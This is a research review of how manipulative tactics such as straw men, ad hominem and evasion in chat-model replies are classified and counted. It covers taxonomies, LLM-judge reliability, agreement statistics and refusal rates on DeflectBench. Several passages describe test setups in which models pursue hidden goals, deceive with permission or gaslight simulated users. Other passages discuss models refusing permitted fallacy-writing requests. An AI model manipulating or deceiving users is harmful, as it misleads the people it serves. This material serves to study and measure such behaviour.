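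*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 strategies for a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. It adapts most of them from earlier research on AI. For example, its three forms of gaslighting come from a study of whether a language model can gaslight people, and bluffing comes from work on a system that played the board game Diplomacy.

Six of the strategies concern information: fabrication, faking authority, doubling down on an error the user has pointed out, denying facts the user has described, obfuscation, and "perspectival subversion", which means blaming the user's sensitivity or inexperience for a problem that has another cause. Five work through emotion: flattering the user to gain trust, agreeing with a belief the model has recognised as wrong, false urgency, encouraging dependency, and emotional blackmail. The remaining four resemble moves in a game: bluffing,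 conceding a minor point to win the main one, claiming to share the user's goal while pursuing another, and pretending to be neutral while steering the user towards a conclusion.

In each test, one model plays an assistant with a hidden goal and another plays a user with particular weaknesses. They talk for four rounds. Before each reply, the assistant writes its thoughts about strategy, which the user cannot see. An LLM judge then compares the thoughts with the replies and gives each strategy a single score from 0 to 10 for the whole dialogue.

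The rules for eight of the 15 strategies refer to the model's written thoughts. A reply counts as sycophantic agreement, for instance, only if the model recognises in its thoughts that the user is wrong and then agrees anyway. Judged on the reply alone, the agreement could be an honest mistake. These rules bring *CogManip* closer than the other lists to the philosophers' view that manipulation is intentional, but they also make it only partly a behavioural taxonomy. Nobody can apply them as written to a forum post, or to a chat in which the model's reasoning is hidden. The thoughts are also weaker evidence of intent than they seem, because the prompt includes the hidden goal and a question about how the model plans to achieve it.

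The threshold for a positive score is very low. Yue and colleagues tell the judge to count even one extra sympathetic sentence as manipulation if the model planned it for effect, and to find as many strategies as possible in each round. A low positive score may therefore reflect little more than ordinary tact used to pursue the assigned goal.

### Lists that start from the text

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, were looking for political bias in replies that don't openly take a side. Most of them work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. They adapted earlier research on bias in the news into a taxonomy of 38 techniques:

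- **Information selection (5 techniques)**, such as cherry-picking facts.
- **Framing and emphasis (8)**, such as burying a point in the middle of a paragraph.
- **Linguistic manipulation (8)**, such as putting an opponent's term in scare quotes.
- **Agency and causality (7)**, such as writing "mistakes were made" to avoid naming who made them.
- **Sourcing and authority (5)**, such as calling one side's source a "respected analyst" and the other's a "partisan blogger".
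- **Rhetorical deflection (3)**, which covers ways to dismiss an argument without engaging with its substance.
- **Epistemic double standards (2)**, such as demanding strong evidence from only one side.

Phan and colleagues' category of rhetorical deflection includes the straw man, the "subtle ad hominem" (drawing attention to a source's character, motives or associations instead of the information), and a single item for whataboutism and tu quoque. Textbooks usually treat tu quoque as a kind of ad hominem, but Phan and colleagues would put "A drove here tonight" under the combined item. They also define the straw man more narrowly than logicians do. Their definition covers distortion, but they list choosing a weak opponent to represent a whole side as "nut-picking", under information selection. They put the phrase "critics say", which often introduces an invented opponent, under vague sourcing.

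Evasion also appears in more than one technique. One linguistic technique, "moralizing, evading, or downplaying", covers phrases suggesting that a question is too sensitive or uncertain to answer plainly. Another, "weaponized nuance", means appealing to complexity only when the clear conclusion would be inconvenient.

An LLM judge scores replies in pairs, such as a model's criticism of socialism and its criticism of capitalism, and rates each pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. The judge uses the taxonomy as a guide and doesn't have to check for each technique. The score depends on the difference between the two replies, so a straw man in only one of them suggests bias, while equally unfair straw men in both could leave the score unchanged. This is a sensible way to measure political slant, because many of the techniques are defensible when they occur once, but it doesn't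 measure how often a model uses straw men.

The European Commission's glossary of persuasion techniques also starts from the text, although it was made for human writing. It grew out of research on propaganda in the news. Its users mark each passage in which a technique occurs, so they can record several instances of the same technique in one article. The glossary lists the straw man, red herrings and whataboutism as forms of distraction, and divides personal attacks into several kinds of attack on reputation, including name-calling and guilt by association. It is a better starting point for studying debates than most of the lists made for AI. However, a news article has only one author, so the glossary does not need to cover what happens between two speakers, such as a refusal to answer a direct question.

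### A list built from what models write

Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) presented a taxonomy in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, a paper at CHI, the human-computer interaction conference. They worried that a list based only on existing theory would miss tactics peculiar to language models, so they also examined 3,360 arguments written by models. Of these arguments, 840 came from an earlier Anthropic project in which five Claude models argued for claims on social issues with permission to deceive. Yeo and colleagues followed the same procedure to collect 840 arguments from each of the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek model families.

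Two people and three language models read each argument, and each reader named the main deceptive pattern and quoted the sentences that showed it. The researchers never gave a model arguments from its own family, because it might have treated patterns common in its own writing as normal. In an argument against relaxing the rules on imported medicines, one reader labelled a warning about opening "the floodgates" to counterfeit drugs an appeal to fear. The experts later merged that label with appeals to pity and similar patterns under "emotional manipulation".

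After this merging, 79 candidate strategies remained. Five experts in AI safety then applied two tests to each. The strategy had to appeal to logic, emotion or the speaker's credibility, the three means of persuasion in classical rhetoric, and it had to distort information by falsifying it, concealing it or equivocating about it. These forms of distortion come from Information Manipulation Theory, which treats deception as violating the ordinary expectations of conversation, including the expectation that a contribution will be relevant. The experts agreed well in applying the tests (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They combined the strategies that passed both tests into eight broad ones, including information manipulation, uncertainty exploitation, authority misuse, topic manipulation and manipulative framing.

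A straw man would pass the second test because it gives false information about what somebody thinks, but an ad hominem might not. For example, "A sells bicycles, so ignore her" uses a true statement and conceals nothing, so it would not count as deceptive under these rules, however bad the argument is.

The source material also affects what such a list can contain. Every argument was a single message of about 250 words with no reply, so a model could change the subject but couldn't dodge a follow-up question. Each reader named only the main pattern in each argument, so a brief straw man in the middle of a frightening story would probably have gone unrecorded. Because the models had permission to deceive, the list describes what they do under that permission rather than in ordinary use.

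### Where the three tactics appear

The table gives the closest entry where a list has no item for a tactic.

| List | Straw man | Ad hominem | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| El-Sayed and colleagues, six mechanisms | None | None; closest are othering and scapegoating | None; closest is cherry-picking |
| Akbulut and colleagues, eight cues | None | None; closest is "othering and maligning" | None |
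| Yue and colleagues, 15 strategies | None | None; closest is perspectival subversion | Obfuscation, and changing the subject as part of doubling down |
| Phan and colleagues, 38 techniques | Straw man argument; nut-picking for the selection form | Subtle ad hominem; tu quoque is under deflection | Deflection; "moralizing, evading, or downplaying"; weaponized nuance |
| Yeo and colleagues, eight strategies | Fits the definition of deception | Fits only if it distorts information | Closest by name is topic manipulation |
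| European Commission glossary | Straw man | Several attacks on reputation | Red herring and whataboutism |

The "obfuscation" category in *CogManip* matches evasion more closely than its name suggests. Its rule covers a model that avoids a clear answer for two or more rounds in a row when the user has asked for a judgement about a risk or an error. A single evasive reply would not meet that part of the rule, but the rule also covers redefining the risk to make it sound smaller.

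Perspectival subversion is a looser match for ad hominem. If a user complains about a faulty product and the assistant replies that she is too anxious, the assistant is using a claim about her to avoid her complaint, much as an ad hominem would. But the strategy doesn't cover attacks on third parties, which may be more common when a model argues with someone about politics.

### Why the lists disagree

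The people who made these lists asked different questions. People who study argument ask whether a move is fair to the other person's position. Psychologists are more interested in how a message affects its listener, and propaganda researchers look for features that readers can find in the text.

Suppose a user tells a chat model that the High Street should be closed to cars on Saturdays, and the model replies, "Shutting out cars all week would finish off the shops, and your neighbours would never forgive you. The people who dream up these schemes have never run a business." A logician would find a straw man, because the user proposed closing the street only on Saturdays, and an ad hominem in the remark about business experience. A psychologist using the list by El-Sayed and colleagues might find fearmongering about the shops, pressure to conform in the mention of the neighbours, and othering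 in "the people who dream up these schemes". A researcher of propaganda would probably notice the straw man, the personal attack, and the loaded phrases "finish off" and "dream up".

All three counts are correct, but small changes to the reply would affect them differently. If the model had written "on Saturdays" instead of "all week", the straw man would disappear, while the fear and social pressure would remain. If it had written only "A ban on cars all week would make deliveries difficult", the straw man would be the only tactic left. That calm, reasonable-sounding sentence would probably score zero on a list made from psychology, even though it could mislead anyone who hadn't seen the user's message.

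Counts from different lists are therefore not comparable, even for the same model on the same topic. A list for ordinary conversations about health or money can reasonably prioritize fear, false urgency and dependency, because these can push a person into a bad decision without any debate. But a list without straw men or evasion is poorly suited to studying debate. For example, a low count on DeepMind's eight cues would be almost no evidence that a model represents its opponents fairly.

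### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

The lists also depend on how their authors define manipulation, and a major disagreement is whether it must be covert. Yue and colleagues define manipulation as a "strategic and covert" form of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues say manipulation relies on covert tactics when they contrast it with coercion, but they leave covertness out of their formal definition.

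In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) drew on theories and data in the existing literature to compile 42 techniques, grouped into seven strategies. They intended the taxonomy to apply to any conversation, including one with a chatbot. To find out how the techniques look to the people on the receiving end, they asked 164 people in the United Kingdom to rate them on how covert or overt the speaker's intentions were, how much choice the listener would have, how well the technique would work and how much harm it could do. Participants also rated how persuasive, manipulative or coercive each technique was.

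Participants rated persuasive techniques as covert and low in harm, and manipulative and coercive techniques as overt and high in harm. Muir and colleagues, following most of the theoretical literature, had predicted that people would see persuasive techniques as overt and manipulative or coercive ones as covert. Some techniques fitted both groups, and individuals varied a great deal in how they saw them. Muir and colleagues suggest that even humour and friendliness can get past a listener's defences by hiding what the speaker wants.

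This counts against definitions that require manipulation to be hidden, but it doesn't refute them. The participants were judging the techniques from the position of a potential target, and a technique is much easier to see through when a researcher has just pointed it out. People may also think of manipulation as obvious because they remember the cases they noticed. In addition, the techniques rated as manipulative fell into the same group as the coercive ones. A threat has to be overt to work, since the listener must understand what will happen if they refuse. Threats may therefore have made the group look more overt than its manipulative techniques are.

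Even with these reservations, the ratings are a good reason not to use covertness as a test. Muir and colleagues give the example of a friend who gets you to go to the pub when you can't afford it by implying that you'd be a bad friend if you refused. You may know what your friend is doing and still give in because you feel guilty. A definition that required covertness would exclude this case, and one that treated covertness as sufficient would include a salesperson who tells a joke to put a customer at ease. A definition by mechanism doesn't depend on whether the influence is hidden.

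Requiring manipulation to be covert would also give odd results in debates. A straw man in a forum could count as manipulative towards a reader who missed the earlier posts but not towards the user whose view it distorts.

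## How are the tactics counted, and how far can the counts be trusted?

To count tactics, researchers collect exchanges, decide what counts as one item, write labelling rules, and have people or an LLM judge apply the rules. They then check whether the labellers agree, and divide the number of items with the tactic by the total number of items. The resulting rates are fairly reliable for showing large differences between models or instructions measured the same way. They are much less reliable as absolute figures, especially for tactics that are rare or that depend on what someone said earlier.

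### Collecting the exchanges

Some studies use single prompts instead of conversations. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) combined 80 claims with 15 prompts asking for a way to deflect them, and ran each combination five times on each of four models. This produced 23,990 usable replies. Single prompts cost little to run and are easy to repeat, but they miss tactics that take more than one turn, such as moving the goalposts.

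Akbulut and colleagues collected conversations about public policy with both real and simulated users. A second language model played the simulated users, with instructions to be well or poorly informed and to resist or accept advice. The table shows the share of replies in which an LLM judge found at least one of the eight manipulative cues.

| Instruction to the model | Real participants | Simulated participants |
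|---|---|---|
| Use manipulative techniques | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Pursue a covert goal, method left open | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the participant decide | Not tested | 1.9% |

The rates were more than twice as high with simulated participants as with real ones. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because real and simulated people behave differently in conversation. They also note that they could prompt the model to be more adversarial when no real person would read its replies, so the instructions may account for some of the gap. With both kinds of participant, the model used cues about three times as often when told to manipulate as when given only the covert goal. Simulated participants therefore seem adequate for comparing instructions, but they are a poor guide to how often real people encounter manipulation.

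### Choosing the unit

The unit that researchers count may be a span (the exact words that make up the tactic), a whole reply or a whole conversation.

Suppose a model has 10 conversations and gives five replies in each. In one conversation, two replies contain one straw man each and a third reply contains two. In another, a single reply contains one. The other eight conversations contain none.

| Unit | Count | Rate |
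|---|---|---|
| Span | 5 straw men | 10 per 100 replies |
| Reply | 4 of 50 | 8% |
| Conversation | 2 of 10 | 20% |

The model's developer could truthfully report 8%, and a critic could just as truthfully report 20%.

The share of conversations that contain a tactic also depends on their length. If every reply had an independent 5% chance of containing a straw man, about 23% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one, compared with about 64% of twenty-reply conversations. Counting by reply reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a long reply has more room for a tactic than a short one. In Kanke's data, the average reply ranged from 65 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) for Grok 4.3 to 493 for Claude Opus 4.7.

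Akbulut and colleagues calculate the overall rate by counting replies with at least one cue, so a reply with three cues counts once. But their chart of individual cues shows each cue as a share of all the cues found. If appeals to guilt made up a fifth of the cues, that would not mean a fifth of replies contained one.

Replies from the same conversation are also not independent evidence. In the example, three of the four affected replies came from one conversation, perhaps because the user said something that provoked them. Kanke had a similar problem with replies to the same claim, and so drew 1,000 random samples of whole claims rather than single replies, recalculated the rates for each sample, and reported the range that covered 95% of the results.

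### Writing the rubric

A rubric tells the labeller what counts as an instance of each tactic. *Follow My Lead* (2025) breaks the definition of each fallacy into yes/no questions that a model can answer separately. For a straw man, the questions might be:

- Does the reply attribute a position to the other person?
- Does that position differ from what the person said?
- Does the reply argue against the altered version?
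- Would the objection fail against the original?

The reply contains a straw man only if all four answers are yes. If two labellers disagree, the researchers can see which question caused the disagreement.

Small decisions in a rubric can change the count considerably. Kanke's judges saw a claim and a reply, wrote one sentence of reasoning, and gave a 1 or 0 for each of eight labels. If a reply said "A whataboutism would be:" and then supplied one, the judges had to mark whataboutism as present, even though the model had warned the reader. But if the reply contained any explicit refusal, they had to set every other label to 0. So a model that declined to attack an opponent and then did so anyway would be counted as using no fallacy.

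Other definitions require knowledge that a transcript may not contain. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to fear as exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones, so the labeller has to know how serious the danger is. Their cue "doubt in environment" covers questioning information from other people or from institutions such as the media, with no exception for justified doubts. A model that correctly pointed out an error in a newspaper report might get this label. This could partly explain why the cue was relatively prominent in the simulated conversations where the model was meant only to help.

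### How DeepMind checked its judge

People can label a small collection of replies by hand, but researchers usually give thousands of replies to an LLM judge and compare its labels with human ones on a sample. Akbulut and colleagues assembled 499 replies from 271 conversations, some simulated and some from earlier versions of their studies. They collected 5,401 labels from crowd workers, and others from experts and their own team. An appendix describes three checks, which used different material and people.

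| Material | Who supplied the human labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear examples with and without each cue | Two to five outside professors who study manipulation and related subjects | Accuracy 0.948, precision 0.928, recall 0.938 |
| Hard cases: up to 100 replies per cue that an earlier judge had flagged | Two people per reply, using written definitions and examples | Accuracy 0.573, precision 0.699 |
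| A small number of the hard cases | Experts in the field | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15 with the judge and -0.046 with laypeople |

Accuracy is the share of the judge's labels that match the human labels. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that the humans confirm, and recall is the share of the humans' positive cases that the judge flags.

The accuracy of 0.948 is good evidence that the judge can apply the definitions to clear examples. Its error rate on ordinary replies is probably lower than the 43% implied by its accuracy of 0.573 on the hard cases, because those cases included no obvious negatives and most ordinary replies are presumably easier. Pooled over all eight cues, the figures for the hard cases imply that the judge missed at least 24% of the cues that the human labellers saw, which fits the researchers' description of the judge as conservative.

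But the humans may have been wrong. The experts agreed with laypeople slightly less than chance would predict, and with the judge slightly more. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has captured a "more stable, albeit conservative, representation" of the cues. That seems generous, since the sample was small and the experts' alpha of 0.15 with the judge is still close to chance. Borderline cases may have no settled answer for a judge to match. The researchers say that the cues are partly open to interpretation and lack precise linguistic markers.

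### Two measures of agreement

Without human labels to compare against, researchers can still report how well two judges agree. Kanke used two models as judges, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, from different companies because a model may favour text from its own family. Neither judge was given the name of the model that wrote a reply or the prompt that the reply answered.

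One of the eight labels, "soft refusal", was for replies that contain a deflection but weaken it with surrounding disclaimers. About 5% of replies had this label, and the judges agreed on 94.7% of all replies. If each judge applied the label to exactly 5% of replies, then out of every 2,000, both judges would apply it to 47, only one would apply it to 106, and neither would apply it to 1,847.

The raw figure of 94.7% is misleading, because two judges who each picked 5% of replies at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct for this with the same formula:

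$$\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The measures differ in how they estimate $p_e$. Kappa supposes that each judge labels at random but keeps to its usual rate. Two such judges would both apply the label to 0.25% of replies and both withhold it from 90.25%, so

$$p_e=0.05^2+0.95^2=0.905, \qquad \kappa=\frac{0.947-0.905}{1-0.905}\approx 0.44.$$

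(Kanke reports 0.45; the inputs here are rounded.) AC1 supposes instead that judges guess only on some of the items, and it treats chance agreement as low when nearly all the items fall into one category. With two categories,

$$p_e=2\times0.05\times0.95=0.095, \qquad AC1=\frac{0.947-0.095}{1-0.095}\approx 0.94.$$

If each judge had applied the label to half the replies, both measures would have put chance agreement at 50% and given the same score.

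Both figures are right. AC1 is high mostly because neither judge labelled 1,847 of the replies, and it fairly summarises how consistently the judges sorted the replies overall. Kappa is low because the judges had difficulty with the label itself. When one judge found a soft refusal, the other agreed only 47% of the time. Kappa is therefore more useful for anyone who wants to pick out the soft refusals and study them.

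| Label | Raw agreement | Share of replies | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 98.9% | 25% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Ad hominem | 94.9% | 26% | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Whataboutism | 93.6% | 28% | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Red herring | 84.5% | 39% | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Soft refusal | 94.7% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.94 |

Red herrings score fairly low on both measures, so rarity can't explain the low scores. The rubric defines a red herring as an irrelevant or loosely related topic, and judges can reasonably disagree about how loose the relation has to be to count.

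Neither measure shows that the labels are correct. If both judges marked every rude reply as an ad hominem, their kappa and AC1 would both be 1, but many of the labels would be wrong, because an insult alone is not an ad hominem. Kanke says the agreement figures establish reliability rather than validity. No person had checked the judges' labels, so Kanke treats the rates for the subtler categories as provisional.

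### From labels to a rate

When a tactic is rare, even an accurate judge can produce a badly inflated rate. Suppose 1,000 replies include 20 that contain a straw man. A judge with 94% recall finds about 19 of them. If it also has a false-alarm rate of 5%, it wrongly flags 49 of the other 980. The share of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.94\times20}{0.94\times20+0.05\times980}=\frac{18.8}{67.8}\approx 28\%.$$

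Researchers who simply counted the flags would report a rate of 6.8%, when the true rate is 2%.

These numbers are illustrative, but they are close to those for DeepMind's judge. Its scores on the clear examples, pooled over all eight cues, imply a false-alarm rate of a little under 5%. They also imply that about 39% of the examples contained the cue, which is why precision was as high as 0.928. With the same skill, the judge would have much lower precision on material where manipulation was rare.

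However, the judge's false-alarm rate on ordinary replies may be lower. In the simulated conversations where the model was only trying to help, the judge flagged 1.9% of replies in total, so at most 1.9% of replies were wrongly flagged. With a false-alarm rate of 1.9%, about half of the flags in the example would be right.

False alarms also make models look more alike than they are. If a second model used straw men in 40 of 1,000 replies, the judge would flag about 86 replies, compared with 68 for the first model. The second model uses the tactic twice as often, but its reported rate is only about a quarter higher.

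Researchers who know the judge's recall and false-alarm rate on similar material can correct the total:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{flagged rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{recall}-\text{false-alarm rate}}=\frac{0.0678-0.05}{0.94-0.05}=0.02.$$

When the tactic is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the corrected estimate a lot. If the researchers assumed a rate of 6% instead of 5%, their estimate would fall from 2% to about 0.9%. It is safer to have people read all 68 flagged replies, plus a random sample of the others to look for misses.

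### How well models recognise fallacies

Researchers have tested models on labelled fallacies since before LLM judges were common. They often report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall and is low if either is low.

Early results were poor. According to Kanke's summary, Jin and colleagues introduced the LOGIC dataset in 2022 with 2,449 examples of 13 fallacies, and the models they trained for the task had F1 scores below 0.55. In 2023, Helwe and colleagues combined five earlier datasets into a taxonomy of 23 types. Even strong language models of the time scored below 0.15 at naming the exact type, and red herrings were among the hardest. LOGIC is still in use, although its examples are simpler than most real arguments. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) took all its patterns from LOGIC because the sentences are clear and straightforward, but acknowledges that they don't cover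 the full range of fallacies.

More recent models seldom miss a fallacy, but they often find one where there isn't any. *Socrates or Smartypants* (Xu, Ding and colleagues) tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on 502 posts from a Reddit forum for deliberately bad science questions, such as "Why do meteors always land in craters?", and 502 logically sound sentences. F1 scores for identifying fallacious sentences ranged from 0.845 to 0.934. Since the models missed almost no fallacies, those scores imply that they wrongly flagged roughly 14% to 37% of the sound sentences.

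Models that reason step by step before answering tended to do worse at this task, apparently because they overanalysed harmless sentences. For example, Claude 3.7 mistook the advice that a beginner should start with a flat board for an overgeneralisation. But when a fallacy was present, the reasoning models were generally better at naming its type.

A possible explanation is that models learn what fallacies look like without learning to tell when an argument of that kind is sound. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, point out that many fallacies share their pattern with a legitimate argument. For example, citing a talk-show host on the climate is a fallacious appeal to authority, but citing a climatologist is not. They sampled 183 examples labelled non-fallacious from four benchmarks and found only three sound arguments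 that shared a pattern with one of the fallacies. A model can therefore do well on these benchmarks by recognising patterns, without judging whether they are misused.

To test this, Singh and colleagues had a language model write sound arguments that used the same patterns as known fallacies. Three people checked a sample of 72, and the researchers counted 67 as valid. The table shows how often four models classified sound arguments as fallacious.

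| Model | The benchmark's own non-fallacious examples | New sound arguments with a fallacy's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on the benchmark | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

These rates depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. For the last three models, they come from a prompt that asked for the type of fallacy. When the prompt asked only whether the argument was fallacious, all three flagged the new arguments less often than the benchmark's own examples, by 7.7 to 33.2 percentage points. A judge's false-alarm rate therefore applies only to a particular model and prompt, and researchers should measure it again if they change either.

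Singh and colleagues also warn that error rates on specially written arguments don't predict how often a model would make mistakes in normal use. The shared task Touché 2026 had collected 473 non-fallacious arguments because they resembled fallacies, mostly from real Reddit discussions. A ModernBERT model wrongly flagged 26.2% of these as fallacies, compared with 16.3% of ordinary non-fallacious Reddit comments and 42.9% of the specially written arguments. This error therefore also occurs outside the laboratory, but probably less often.

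Claude Haiku 4.5 was also one of the two judges in *DeflectBench*. Its high false-alarm rate here doesn't mean it made the same mistakes there, because the prompts and most of the fallacies were different. But if both judges tended to flag fallacies that weren't there, their agreement scores would not show it.

Personal attacks probably cause the same difficulty, although the eight fallacies that Singh and colleagues studied did not include ad hominem. A judge that reacts to the pattern of a personal attack will count both unfair attacks and fair warnings about a witness's interests.

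### Why a straw man needs the original words

Recognising patterns helps even less with a straw man such as "A ban on cars all week would make deliveries difficult", which looks like an ordinary objection if the judge hasn't seen the original proposal.

In *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition*, Alhindi, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2023) trained four versions of the language model T5 on five fallacy datasets together. On passages of propaganda in the news, every version had an F1 of 0.82 or 0.83 for name-calling. For straw men, three versions scored 0 and the best scored 0.11. The researchers explain that name-calling has strong verbal cues, whereas recognizing straw men and other diversions usually requires context from outside the passage. The datasets also had far more examples of some fallacies than of others, which may have contributed to the gap.

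T5 is an old model, and a larger one may have learned what a famous politician has proposed, but it has no access to a private user's message that the researchers left out. The models that Xu and colleagues tested also had trouble recognising quotations taken out of context, which are commonly used to build straw men.

Context helps annotators, but they still disagree in some cases. Alhindi and colleagues had two people label passages from articles about climate change, with comments from climate scientists beside each passage. Their agreement was only 0.47 (kappa), and an expert in argumentation had to decide the final labels.

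A judge that can't see the original message has to guess from the reply's wording whether it is a straw man. Phrases such as "so you're saying" introduce fair summaries as well as distortions, and an extreme position may be exactly what the other person proposed. Researchers who want to count straw men should give the judge the whole exchange, including any earlier message where the user stated the claim. They can test the judge by pairing one reply with two messages. For example, the sentence about deliveries is a straw man if the user proposed closing the street on Saturdays, but a fair objection if the user proposed closing it all week. If the judge gives both pairs the same label, it isn't comparing the reply with the claim. Such a judge could overcount personal attacks and miss most straw men in the same transcripts, so even the ranking of tactics by frequency would be unreliable.

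## Will chat models produce these tactics when asked?

Some chat models write a fallacy almost every time a user asks for one, while others refuse about half of such requests. They also differ in whether they warn the user that the text is a fallacy. The most detailed evidence comes from Kanke's *DeflectBench*, which covers whataboutism, ad hominem and red herrings.

Kanke picked 80 one-sentence claims from a longer list that language models had drafted. Twenty are true, such as "Argentina won the 2022 FIFA World Cup." Twenty are widely accepted opinions, 20 are contested (for example, that the United States should abolish the Electoral College) and 20 are false (for example, that the Earth is flat). Each of the 15 prompts asked the model to deflect one of these claims. Twelve prompts named and defined a single tactic, and the other three left the model some choice. To deflect the World Cup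 claim, a model might bring up France's win in 2018 (whataboutism), say that the speaker has never followed football (ad hominem), or ask whether Qatar should have hosted the tournament (red herring).

Kanke sent each request five times to each of four models, without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company normally adds to its chat product). The table gives the results as percentages of each model's replies.

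| Model | Refused | Labelled the fallacy | Fallacy with no label or disclaimer | Fallacy with heavy disclaimers | Any fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.3 | 51.2 | 0.3 | 24.6 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8 | 33.0 | 14.4 | 1.7 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3 | 19.3 | 79.9 | 3.6 | 99.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.1 | 31.4 | 68.9 | 0.6 | 99.9 |

The columns overlap, because a reply can both label a fallacy and disclaim it.

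These decisions were fairly stable. GPT-5.5, for example, either refused or complied all five times for 92.5% of the combinations of claim and prompt. Kanke's 95% ranges for the refusal rates lie within about 1.5 percentage points of the figures in the table, but they only account for the choice of claims. A different mix of prompts could change the averages far more.

### Labelled compliance

Labelled compliance means producing a requested fallacy while naming it as a fallacy in the same reply. Suppose a user asks for an ad hominem against a neighbour who wants the High Street closed to cars on Saturdays. A model might reply, "An ad hominem would be 'She sells bicycles, so of course she wants the cars gone.'" An unlabelled reply would contain only the sentence about the bicycles. The attack is the same in both, but a user is much less likely to mistake the labelled version for a serious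 argument.

Claude labelled about 99% of its replies that contained a fallacy, GPT-5.5 69%, Grok 31% and DeepSeek 19%. A benchmark that recorded only refusals would not measure these differences. Claude and GPT-5.5 would have similar scores, although GPT-5.5 supplied a fallacy with no label or disclaimer more than 40 times as often as Claude. DeepSeek and Grok would have practically the same score.

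*RefusalBench* (2026), a test that uses prompts about biological research, includes a binary measure of this sort for 15 prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse. A program records a refusal if it finds a strong refusal phrase in the first 600 characters of the reply. This is a reasonable way to check requests that should always be refused, but it would have put Kanke's labelled and unlabelled fallacies in the same category.

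Searching for phrases also works best when models refuse predictably. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals were identical ("I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request"), while newer models vary their wording and give reasons.

When a prompt named one or more tactics, 64.4% of Grok's replies contained a fallacy with no label or disclaimer, compared with 98.7% when the prompt named none. Kanke suggests that naming a fallacy gives the model a specific concept to label. If so, the label partly reflects the request and shouldn't always be treated as a considered warning.

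Kanke also proposes searching for these labels as an easy way for developers to monitor how often their models generate fallacies. This would work well for Claude but would miss most of the fallacies from DeepSeek and Grok.

### What affects refusal

Whether a model refuses depends far more on how the request is worded than on the claim. With the same 80 claims, rewording the request alone could change a model's refusal rate by nearly 100 percentage points.

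Whether the claim was true made little difference to the average refusal rate. Across the four models, the rate was 27.1% for true claims, 24.7% for widely accepted opinions, 23.2% for contested claims and 25.5% for false ones. Claude was an exception, refusing 54.3% of requests to deflect a true claim and 38.7% of requests to deflect a contested one. The averages imply that the other three models, taken together, refused equally often in both cases, so Claude accounts for the whole difference between those two averages. In eight replies, Claude defended the claim, as in "I'm not going to help deflect from that claim, because it's actually true."

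It isn't obvious that a model's refusal should depend on whether the claim under attack is true. A personal attack on someone who believes the Earth is flat is as irrelevant to the shape of the Earth as one on an astronomer. A developer worried about process harm therefore has no reason to treat the two requests differently. The claim's truth does matter for outcomes, because an audience distracted from a true claim may end up with a false belief.

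Refusal rates depended more on the tactic requested than on whether the claim was true. For each tactic, the table averages Kanke's refusal rates over the four prompts that asked for it by name.

| Model | Ad hominem | Red herring | Whataboutism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74% | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 51% | 51% |

DeepSeek and Grok almost never refused any of the three.

Claude and GPT-5.5 may have been reacting to a named person rather than to the fallacy. Every request for an ad hominem attributed the claim to a fictional opponent, Jordan Ivanov, because a personal attack needs a target. The requests that named the other two tactics, whataboutism and red herrings, didn't mention him. Kanke points out that the name was the same in all the ad hominem requests, while refusal varied enormously between them. So the name alone doesn't make a model refuse, but it could still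 explain some of the gap between tactics. To find out, researchers would have to name an opponent in those other requests too.

When the models did comply, they probably used the requested tactic nearly every time. Kanke writes instead that Claude and GPT-5.5 substituted another fallacy in roughly half the cases where they complied. The reported match rates are 52.7% for Claude and 42.2% for GPT-5.5, but these almost exactly equal the share of all single-tactic requests, including refused ones, that produced any fallacy. The rest therefore seems to consist of refusals, not substitutions. DeepSeek and Grok often went beyond the request, combining two or more types of fallacy in 49.1% and 37.1% of their replies, respectively.

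When Kanke asked models to deflect a claim but didn't name a tactic, they mostly changed the subject. The test's design partly explains this result, because a model that avoids the substance of a claim has to write about something else, which the rubric will usually count as a red herring. Still, the result suggests that people looking for manipulation in AI-written political messages should expect more changes of subject than insults.

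### The missing straw man, and other gaps

*DeflectBench* has no straw man condition, so its refusal rates are not direct evidence of how models respond when asked to distort an opponent's view.

Models can write straw men. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate 19,492 fallacious arguments for false answers to 1,952 factual questions. They wanted ten arguments per question, each using a different type of fallacy, including straw men, ad hominem and red herrings. One model invented supporting "facts", others wrote the arguments, and another checked that each argument contained the right fallacy and sent it back if it did not. The total is only 28 short of the full 19,520, so nearly every question must have received a straw man that passed the check. Shen and colleagues were testing resistance to fallacies and did not report how often the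 writing models refused, or how many attempts an acceptable straw man took.

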